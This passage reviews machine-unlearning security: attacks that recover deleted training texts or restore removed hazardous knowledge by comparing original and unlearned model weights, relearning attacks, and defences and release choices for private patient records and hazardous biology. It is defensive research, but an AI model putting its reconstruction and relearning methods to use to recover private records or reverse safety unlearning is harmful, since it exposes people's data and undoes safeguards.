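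Text is harder to recover because words are discrete, so a search can't adjust them in small steps. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, instead search over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. They keep each number within the range found in real embeddings, then turn the result back into words. Their attack, TULA, assumes that the outsider knows which unlearning method the developer used.

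They fine-tuned two language models to classify short comments by the writer's age group or income level. GPT-4 agents had written the comments. Each original model trained on 1,000 comments and then unlearned one. The scores are ROUGE-1, roughly the percentage of the deleted comment's words that the attack recovered.

| Unlearning method | Pythia-1.4B, age | Pythia-1.4B, income | OPT-1.3B, age | OPT-1.3B, income |
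|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 81.0 | 81.9 | 43.6 | 38.1 |
| Maximising KL divergence | 78.8 | 65.8 | 15.1 | 17.4 |
| NPO | 69.6 | 74.3 | 32.1 | 31.3 |
| Negation | 81.9 | 72.6 | 41.3 | 47.0 |

The attack on the negated Pythia model returned one comment about film school as "film school grind pays off here - editing gig", missing only the end of the sentence. Elsewhere, the word order was often wrong. With NPO on the age data, the Pythia score for pairs of neighbouring words was 32.3. The large gap between two models of similar size suggests that success depends heavily on details of the model or the search, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety.

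Negation leaks about as much as gradient ascent here. This makes sense because its δ is a scaled and reversed fine-tuning update on the forget set, which an outsider can treat as an ordinary training gradient.

Gradient ascent made four passes over the deleted comment and NPO made seven, so the attack can still work when the update takes a few steps. Deleting several comments together weakened the attack much more. With gradient ascent on Pythia and the age data, ROUGE-1 fell from 81 for one comment to 33 for two and 19 for eight.

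Geometry accounts for this kind of decline. If k deleted texts have gradients of equal size at right angles to one another, the cosine between δ and any one of them is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two texts, 0.35 for eight and 0.09 for 128. When many texts are deleted, even a correct guess at one of them matches δ only weakly, so the search has little to guide it.

A retain-set term mixes in gradients unrelated to the deleted data. *WARP* describes a filter that removes the part of δ that lies along gradients still present in the unlearned model, which mostly come from the retain set, and keeps the directions that were active in the original model. *WARP* then searches for an input that matches what is left. The filter can remove interference from the retain set, but the gradients of many deleted texts would still overlap.

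### Listing the tokens that changed

A more recent attack on language models mostly avoids this overlap. A model's embedding table has one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Unless the model also uses this table to score its output, gradient descent changes only the rows for tokens that appear in the text. *TRACE* (2026) subtracts one model's table from the other's to list the tokens involved in unlearning. In one test with gradient ascent on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the list contained every token of the deleted texts and no others.

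This step needs only δ. Someone who has neither model could check whether the pieces of an unusual surname are on the list.

To put the tokens in order, the outsider needs both models. The search builds candidate texts one token at a time and scores each one by

(P_u − P_o) / P_o^A,

where P_o and P_u are the text's perplexities under the original and unlearned models, and the exponent A grows with the length of the text. The numerator is large when unlearning made the text much less likely. The denominator penalises text that the original model finds implausible. With A = 2, a passage with perplexities of 4 and 40 scores 2.25, while a jumble with perplexities of 400 and 900 scores about 0.003.

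The search first keeps a wide range of openings, then completes each one separately, so that one easy text doesn't crowd out the others. It needs no information about the deleted data, whereas the extraction method in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* needs the start of each passage.

The table shows the percentage of deleted texts that the attack on Llama-2-7B recovered word for word.

| Number of deleted texts | TOFU, gradient ascent | TOFU, NPO | MUSE, gradient ascent | MUSE, NPO |
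|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.0 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 95.0 |
| 16 | 92.5 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| 32 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 86.6 |
| 128 | 71.1 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 74.2 |

Part of the decline comes from the limited width of the search. When 32 MUSE texts were unlearned with NPO, keeping three times as many candidates raised recovery from 86.6% to 92.8%. Larger size did not protect models from the attack. When eight TOFU texts were unlearned with gradient ascent, the attack recovered 78.8% from TinyLlama and 93.8% from the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2.

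The original model's memory accounts for only a minority of these recoveries. When the researchers ranked candidates from the same token list by the original model's perplexity alone, they recovered 28.8% of the eight TOFU texts from Llama-2-7B after gradient ascent, compared with 95% for the full method. Adding a retain-set term to the unlearning objective hardly affected the full method, which still recovered 92.5% with one such variant.

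More passes of unlearning barely affected recovery, although the analysis of gradient matching would predict otherwise for a long run. Extra steps move δ away from the original gradient, but they don't remove tokens from the list, and they usually widen the gap in perplexity. Recovery depended far more on how well the original model had learned the text. On TinyLlama, with eight MUSE texts and NPO, recovery rose from 51% after four training passes over the data to 84% after six.

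That dependence is the main reason to be cautious about the high figures. The researchers first fine-tuned every original model on the benchmark, so the models had learned the deleted texts unusually well. A personal detail that appeared once in a huge training corpus would probably be much harder to recover. The search is also set to find about one and a half times as many texts as the developer deleted, which assumes that the outsider roughly knows that number. The score counts the deleted texts that match some reconstruction but ignores false reconstructions.

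Quantising the published unlearned model to 4 bits didn't weaken the attack, which recovered 95% of eight MUSE texts from Llama-2-7B after NPO both with and without quantisation. Setting half the weights to zero reduced the overlap with the deleted texts from 0.96 to 0.64, but it also lowered the unlearned model's perplexity on those texts from 16.1 to 5.1, so it partly reversed the unlearning. Exact retraining resisted the attack much better than approximate unlearning did, although the attack still recovered a small fraction of the texts word for word.

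### Updates that leave the embedding table alone

*TRACE* covers gradient ascent, NPO and their variants with retain-set terms, but not methods meant to suppress knowledge. RMU and LUNAR usually change only a few middle layers, so subtracting the embedding tables gives only zeros. Adapters usually leave the embedding table unchanged too.

An outsider would then have to search the whole vocabulary. The researchers tried this on TinyLlama with NPO, using only the two models' token probabilities. They recovered 55% of the eight MUSE texts word for word, down from 76% with the token list. So an adapter that leaves the embeddings unchanged keeps the token list from an outsider, but it may not protect text that the original model knows well.

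A redirection update contains less information for the search to use. In its ideal form, LUNAR's change combines a rule for recognising forget-set inputs with one direction in which to push them. The direction is the same for every deleted record and contains none of the answers. But an outsider with the model could run a list of names through it and see which ones the rule picks out. That would expose whose data the developer removed, but not the data itself. Nobody appears to have tested this on private records.

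### Inferring the class or topic

Working out what kind of data a developer deleted is easier than recovering the data itself. Hu and colleagues inferred which class had been deleted from an image classifier by comparing the outputs of the original and unlearned models. For each of ten classes, they made ten artificial images that the original model assigned to that class with near certainty. They then guessed the class for which the model's confidence fell most after unlearning. When the developer removed a whole class, they were right for all ten classes after approximate unlearning and for nine after retraining. When the developer removed only about five images, they were right for nine classes after approximate unlearning and for three after retraining.

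*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* infers the removed class from the unlearned model alone. An attacker with a few training images copies the unlearned model, freezes all but its final layers, and trains those on small subsets of data. The attacker then compares the new final-layer weights with the unlearned model's to identify the removed class. An attacker with no images can generate a typical input for each class and look for one that the model classifies with unusual uncertainty. The researchers report high success rates against five unlearning methods on four standard image datasets.

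Withholding δ therefore doesn't hide a deleted class. But these attacks choose from a short list, and a random guess among ten classes is right a tenth of the time. The attacks that use only the unlearned model also apply only when an entire class is removed, and Hu and colleagues' attack was less accurate when the developer removed just a few images. One person's record would probably leave an even smaller trace.

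For language models, the nearest equivalent is to infer the topic of the deleted data. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own weight change in words. After training on synthetic weight changes with known descriptions, the adapter can make other compatible models report hidden behaviours or summarise newly learned facts. They studied fine-tuning, not unlearning, but an outsider could try the adapter on θ_o − δ, which for negation or a short gradient-ascent run should resemble a model with extra training on the forget set.

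Another method, from *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), suits large forget sets. It searches millions of documents for a set whose gradients fit the weight change between a base model and its fine-tuned version. With −δ in place of that change, an outsider might identify public documents that resemble the forget set. Overlapping gradients are less of a problem here because the method tries to match their sum rather than isolate one text. It can't produce a record that is missing from the document collection, so it threatens private data much less than direct reconstruction would.

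### Private records and hazardous knowledge

With private data, a single recovered record can do the harm that the deletion was meant to prevent. In the row for 128 deleted texts, the 71.1% means that 91 texts came back word for word. Even a 1% rate would expose some people's records, and an average overlap score could easily hide it. To measure this risk, a developer can add invented records to the forget set, run the attacks, and count how many of those records come back in recognisable form. Names, dates and diagnoses should be counted separately, since a garbled sentence may still contain them.

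Outsiders can also do harm without recovering the wording of the deleted text. Du and colleagues tested whether someone who already knows a text can use only the score each model gives it to tell that the developer deleted it. On 64 comments, half of them deleted, the outsider could classify more than 27 correctly for one mistake after Pythia had been retrained. The best result against an approximate method was about 22. Retraining protected better against reconstruction in the tests on deep networks, but in this test it made it easier to tell which comments had been deleted. Both risks may matter to a patient whose records a hospital model has unlearned.

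Hazardous knowledge, by contrast, is usually spread over many texts, and the forget set is often a sample of published papers, so an outsider who recovers one passage gets something they could have looked up. The tests also give little reason to expect that an outsider could rebuild thousands of papers from δ. Gradient matching already worked less well with only two short comments, and the token list from a large corpus would cover most of the vocabulary, so it would barely narrow the search. *TRACE* did reconstruct 512-token passages from WMDP's texts, with more than twice the overlap that Wu and colleagues' method achieved on Llama-2-7B, even though that method was given the first ten words. But anyone with the unlearned model and δ can subtract δ to restore the model's knowledge of the whole field, so reconstructed passages would add little.

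However, one recovered item could matter as much as a private record if the developer built the forget set from unpublished research, or from questions that experts wrote to cover the most dangerous steps. Even with public papers, learning which ones the developer chose gives an outsider an expert's selection of what is worth reading.

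## Deciding what to publish

An unlearned model can be safe to publish in one form but not in another, because each form gives outsiders different files. The decision depends mostly on whether outsiders can get the original model or the weight change δ, now or later.

### Release options

| Release | What outsiders get | Cost to users and researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned weights, original withheld | A model they can fine-tune to recover the knowledge | Nobody outside can check what unlearning changed |
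| Both models | δ, and everything that δ makes possible | Very little, since researchers can repeat every test |
| Original weights and a separate adapter | The same as with both models, in a smaller download | Unlearning works only for users who load the adapter |
| Adapter merged into the weights, original withheld | The same as with unlearned weights alone | Users can't remove the adapter or replace it |
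| Access through a service only | Answers, and perhaps token probabilities | No offline use, no inspection of weights, dependence on the company |
| Model retrained on filtered data | A model without the removed data, if the filter caught it all | A new training run, and old adapters no longer fit |

If a developer filters the data before the first training run, there is no original model to leak. Retraining after an earlier release is different, because outsiders can compare the new model with the old one. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured how much each kind of second model adds, using Phi-1.5 and removing a tenth of the TOFU dataset. They report this in *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, another version of their paper on output extrapolation.

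| Second model | Removed answers completed word for word | Overlap with retain-set answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original alone) | 7.0% | – |
| Retrained | 12.0% | 0.567 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain-set term | 9.0% | 0.516 |
| NPO | 8.0% | 0.282 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.3% | 0.240 |

The attack recovered more of the removed knowledge when the second model had been unlearned more thoroughly. Part of the gap may come from the settings, since the researchers extrapolated less far for the approximate methods (w = 1.2) than for retraining (w = 2.0). Even so, a developer who publishes the models from both before and after unlearning can't count on careful unlearning to limit the leak. A service that returns only text would block the attack as published, because it needs token probabilities.

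### What merging hides

Merging an adapter into the published weights hides it only from people who lack the original weights. Anyone who has them can subtract them from the merged weights to recover the adapter's effect. Similarly, anyone who gets a leaked copy of the adapter can subtract its effect from the merged weights to recover the original, so the developer should store the adapter file as carefully as the original weights.

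An outsider who has the exact adapter can usually recover the original weights by subtracting it, even if the merged weights were rounded. For example, bf16, a common 16-bit format, has values about 0.00006 apart near 0.0123. If the original weight is 0.01233 and the adapter adds 0.00002, the merged weight rounds back to 0.01233. Subtracting 0.00002 gives 0.01231, which again rounds to 0.01233. Subtraction also recovers the original weight after larger changes, unless the merged weight has moved into a range where bf16 values lie further apart. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, a study from the AI company Reflection, merged eight adapters into bf16 weights and found that rounding erased 37–41% of the nonzero changes, with little effect on behaviour.

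A merged projection is harder to reverse than a merged addition. LOFT, the method of Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, leaves an image classifier's weights alone and inserts a small matrix U before the final layer. If z is the list of features that reaches this layer and W is the layer's matrix, the output changes from Wz to

W U Uᵀ z.

Training chooses U so that UUᵀ keeps most of the variation among retained images and little of it among images to forget. In one test with 768 features, U kept 250 directions and had 192,000 entries. Accuracy on the training images of four removed classes fell from 99.8% to 1.5%. Test accuracy on the other 196 classes was 74.3%, compared with 75.4% after retraining.

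Anyone with the complete model can delete U, so Fang and colleagues advise developers to compute W′ = WUUᵀ before deployment and release only W′, though they say this gives no formal guarantee. The projection discards 518 directions, so even someone with both W′ and U can't calculate W. However, the earlier layers still compute the original features, so an outsider with labelled images of a removed class could probably train a new final layer on those features without recovering W.

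*Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU), which also ends with the release of a merged model. The developer first removes the knowledge with another unlearning method, then trains an adapter that makes it harder to relearn, merges the adapter into the model, and publishes the result with no extra parts. If that adapter leaked, subtracting it would remove the added resistance and leave the model from the first stage. Recovering the original model would also require the first stage's δ.

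### The case for openness

Outsiders found many of the weaknesses in current unlearning methods because developers had published both the original and the unlearned model. Sharma and Trivedi used the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B to discover that restoring a single block undoes most of the unlearning. If developers kept every δ private, users would have to trust the developers' own tests, which can easily miss surviving knowledge.

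Proud and Fram used RMU to remove geography facts from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. After the deepest edits, the models ranked the correct completion first for only 47–60% of the facts. When they instead ranked the candidates by the model's probability of answering "yes" to each, the correct one came first for every fact they tested. Outsiders can run this check on published weights, but not on a service that returns only text.

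Publishing δ also helps with maintenance, since a company that has fine-tuned the original model could add δ to its own version without access to the forget set. δ is easy to distribute as an adapter.

A developer can keep much of this benefit without publishing a sensitive δ by applying the same method and settings to a public model with a harmless forget set, then publishing both models, the code and the training log. The forget set should cover something the model learned in general training, such as geography facts or a little-used programming language, because newly taught facts behave differently when someone tries to make the model relearn them. For the sensitive model, a few outside evaluators could examine δ under the same terms as the original weights and publish their scores.

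### Defences when outsiders have both models

Wu and colleagues tested two ways to make the comparison between models less informative. The first was to add unrelated text, on subjects such as law and physics, while retraining Phi-1.5 without a tenth of MUSE's news articles. Even with ten times as much unrelated text as forget-set text, which more than doubled the computation, extraction declined only slightly and stayed well above the level reached using the original model alone. The attack compares the two models one passage at a time, so general changes in knowledge hardly interfere with it.

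They also added random noise to every training update. At noise levels above 0.4, extraction fell roughly to the level of the original model alone. But at those levels, overlap with retain-set text was barely better than before fine-tuning, so the noise had prevented the model from learning most of what it was supposed to learn.

Targeted changes can cost much less than random noise. UnlearnShield, from Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearnShield*, adds a small change p to an unlearned image classifier to mislead attackers who reconstruct an image by matching the direction of δ. It chooses p by minimising

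1 + cos(δ, δ + p) + ½‖p‖² + ½‖f(x; θ_u) − f(x; θ_u + p)‖,

where f(x; θ) is the output of a model with weights θ for the deleted image x. The first term turns the published difference away from δ, the second keeps the change small, and the third keeps the output for the deleted image where unlearning had put it. The table gives averages over 100 images from CIFAR-10. A similarity of 1 would mean a perfect reconstruction.

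| Defence | Similarity of the reconstruction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.753 | 86.7% |
| Setting 90% of gradient entries to zero | 0.561 | 86.2% |
| Random noise | 0.474 | 10.0% |
| UnlearnShield | 0.288 | 86.2% |

When the attacker knew about the defence and adapted to it, similarity rose only to 0.307. Xue and colleagues removed one image at a time and tested no language models. The third term deliberately preserves the model's output for the deleted record, so an attack that compares outputs would probably work about as well as before. Subtracting the published difference, δ + p, from the published model still gives the original model.

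Certified unlearning offers a mathematical guarantee, usually by adding calibrated noise. In one common definition, the following holds for every set S of possible models:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearned model is in S) / P(retrained model is in S) ≤ e^ε.

With ε = 0.1, the two probabilities differ by at most about 10.5%. This guarantee applies to an outsider who sees only the unlearned model. Exact retraining satisfies it with ε = 0, yet attackers with both the original and retrained models have still recovered records. To protect against attackers who have both models, the developer would also have to limit how much the original model learned from each record by adding noise during its training.

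### Making unlearning harder to undo

Other methods are designed to prevent relearning. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers whose accuracy on the forget set had fallen to about 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised that accuracy to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods, while a retrained model stayed at 50%. They could predict resistance to relearning from the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and from whether the models on the straight line between them still worked well. They then used these measures to design methods that resisted relearning better than earlier ones.

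*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a related idea, repeatedly blending the model's weights with random starting weights as part of its method. If each round kept 95% of the current values, the original weights would make up about 60% of the blend after ten rounds. Distance from the original weights is weak evidence of unlearning on its own, though, since Chen and colleagues' noisy model looked resistant without having unlearned anything.

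Xiao and colleagues concentrate on the direction of the change. Their approximate theory says that relearning for T steps restores a share

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

of the change along a direction, where σ² is the variance of the model's activations along it and c is a constant. Suppose relearning restores 90% along one direction in 100 steps. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same 100 steps would restore only 2.3%. Their method therefore moves the unlearning into these minor directions. To check that the choice of directions mattered, they also excluded random directions instead of the dominant ones. Cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was then 37.6%, compared with 31.6% for the real method.

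UMU training simulates the attack. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on forget-set answers and records the weight change. They apply that change to both the defended model and a frozen copy of the unlearned model, then train the defended model to keep the answers suppressed while matching the frozen copy on the retain set. Because both models receive the same change, the training doesn't penalise ordinary learning.

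The table shows scores after relearning. WMDP scores are percentage accuracy and TOFU scores are percentage overlap with the true answers, so only the two scores within each row are comparable.

| Added method, and what it was added to | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor directions, RMU | WMDP cybersecurity | 54.6 | 53.9 |
| Minor directions, strongest earlier combination | WMDP cybersecurity | 37.2 | 31.6 |
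| Minor directions, strongest earlier combination | WMDP biology | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| UMU, gradient ascent with a retain-set term | TOFU, Llama-3.2-3B | 45.4 | 25.0 |
| UMU, RMU | TOFU, Llama-3.2-3B | 88.0 | 52.3 |

Across three unlearning methods, two benchmarks and two models, UMU lowered the score after relearning on a tenth of the forget set by an average of 28.8 points. Users also need a model that can still learn other things, and some resistant models can't. When Li, Tao and colleagues left the recorded change out of the frozen copy, resistance hardly changed, but accuracy after fine-tuning on news classification fell from 85.2% with full UMU to 78.9%, below the 82.0% without any defence. A test of relearning should therefore always include a harmless new task.

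These methods slow relearning, but they don't stop someone who has δ from subtracting it, which reverses every change at once, whatever its size or direction. A developer who uses one of them still needs to keep the original, the adapter and δ private.

### Fine-tuning services

A company can let customers fine-tune an unlearned model while keeping the weights on its own servers. If a customer's training brings removed knowledge back, the company can add δ again before serving the model. In McKinney and colleagues' experiment, adding δ again partly restored the suppression.

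The company needs to choose how much of δ to add. If the customer's training reversed a fraction c of δ, adding cδ brings the multiplier back to 1. If c is 0.3, adding all of δ would raise the multiplier to 1.7, which might damage the customer's model. Knowledge can also return through changes in other directions, so cδ may be too little. The company could start with cδ and increase the amount until the forget-set score falls, while checking the model's performance on the customer's own task.

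This arrangement gives customers less control, since they can't move their model to another provider or inspect what the company changed. But returning the corrected weights would create a new leak if the unlearned model is public. A customer could repeat the fine-tuning on the public model and subtract the result from the company's version, leaving a multiple of δ plus the differences between the two training runs.

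### When the original is already public

A developer cannot recall copies of a public model, and Wu and colleagues point out that people often save earlier versions for their own fine-tuning. Removing the original from a download site reduces new copies, but the developer should assume that some outsiders already have it.

For hazardous knowledge, publishing an unlearned successor then adds little risk unless extrapolating the weight change produces a model that can do more than the original. The developer should check for this before publishing. The successor can still do some good if companies build products on it instead of the original.

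For private data, releasing a successor can make matters worse because anyone who has the old model can compare the two. A developer could offer the new version only through a service that returns text. If it has to publish weights, it can at least combine many deletion requests in one release, so that the difference between versions doesn't isolate one person. This offers limited protection, since *TRACE* still recovered most of the texts when researchers removed 128 together. A legal deadline for erasure may also prevent the developer from waiting long to collect requests.

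### A private record in a model shared with partners

Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes a public model on patient notes and gives the weights to partner hospitals, and a patient later asks the group to erase their record. The partners already have the original fine-tuned weights, so sending them the full unlearned weights exposes the same information as sending δ as a patch.

Retraining is practical here because the notes entered the model during fine-tuning, so the group can return to the public base and repeat only that stage without the record. But retraining doesn't make it safe for partners to keep both versions. In Wu and colleagues' test with simulated patient notes, the retrained model alone completed none of the 100 removed notes, but combining it with the original recovered one and a half times as many as the original alone.

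The group should therefore ask each partner to delete the original, including backups and saved outputs, and should send the replacement only to those that confirm the deletion in writing. The other partners could use the replacement through a service that returns text without probabilities. They would lose offline use, which may matter a great deal in a hospital, but sending them the weights would leave the patient more exposed than before the request.

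The group also needs evidence that the new model doesn't reveal the record in some other way. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) proposes tests of increasing difficulty. Evaluators start with the original questions, then change the wording, language or script, and finally try deliberate attacks such as relearning. After Llama 3 was made to unlearn TOFU's authors in English, it passed the forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed it in Hindi's native script. A hospital whose staff write notes in two languages should test both, even after retraining, because a translated copy of a deleted note may have stayed in the data.

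One real record isn't enough to measure the risk, so the group can use invented ones. It would fine-tune a test model on the notes plus 300 invented patient records, retrain without those records, and attack each model alone and both together. If the retrained model alone reveals none of the 300, its true leak rate is probably below 1%, since the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is about 3/300. This assumes that the invented records resemble real ones and leak independently of each other. By the same rule, Wu and colleagues' test, which found zero leaks in 100, is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. The group would need to count leaked names, dates and diagnoses separately.

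If the retrained model passes alone but the pair of old and new weights fails, the group can send the new weights only where it trusts that the old ones have been deleted. If the retrained model fails alone, the group shouldn't send the weights to anyone until it knows why. One possible cause is that another document repeats the same details.

### Hazardous knowledge in an open-weight model

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model it trained, but finds during evaluation that the model has hazardous biology knowledge. The company should first decide whether it would be willing to publish the original model. If so, the release doesn't depend on unlearning, and the company can publish both models for research after a sweep below λ = 0. Proud and Fram wrote in November 2026 that open-weight models had not yet reached the level at which removing knowledge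 from the weights becomes critical, so companies may often be willing to publish the original for now.

If the company isn't willing to publish the original, the unlearned model has to remain safe after an attack. Suppose the company allows a score of at most 35% on WMDP's biology questions after relearning. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the original scored 64.0% and RMU scored 49.8% after relearning, so RMU fails. RMU also lowered a general knowledge score from 65.1% to 45.5%, which would be a large loss for users. The combination with minor directions scored 26.4% after relearning and kept general knowledge at 64.5%, so it passes this part of the test.

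One multiple-choice benchmark and one type of attack are not enough to approve the release. The company should also test other question formats, more learning rates and optimisers, and very small training sets. Proud and Fram used RMU to remove the ability to write Perl, a programming language, from Qwen3-8B. Editing one layer stayed within their limits on side effects in all five runs, but eight training examples were enough to recover at least half of the lost performance each time. When they edited every layer, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which left almost no opportunity to stop before the edit damaged related skills.

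The company also has to test the exact file it will publish. When weights are saved in bf16, rounding can erase any change smaller than about 0.2–0.4% of a weight. In two of Proud and Fram's Perl runs, the drop in the likelihood of correct programs after unlearning was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than in the training versions. A company that tested only the training version could therefore publish a model that had unlearned much less than the one it approved. The relearning test should use full precision, because an attacker can use a more precise format than the published one.

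Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning a finished model can't by itself support an open-weight safety case. They used harmless substitutes on models of up to 8 billion parameters and did not test UMU or Xiao and colleagues' minor directions, so a newer method might do better. Until one passes this wider set of tests, the company should offer the capable model only through a service and publish weights only from a model trained on filtered data. It should run the same relearning tests on that model, because filtering also leaves related knowledge that an attacker can build on.

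If a newer method passes and the company publishes the unlearned weights, δ becomes very sensitive. For the combination that reached 26.4%, a leak of δ would let outsiders recover the 37.6 points that relearning did not. The company would have to protect the original, δ and every adapter for as long as anyone has a copy of the published model, which in practice means indefinitely.
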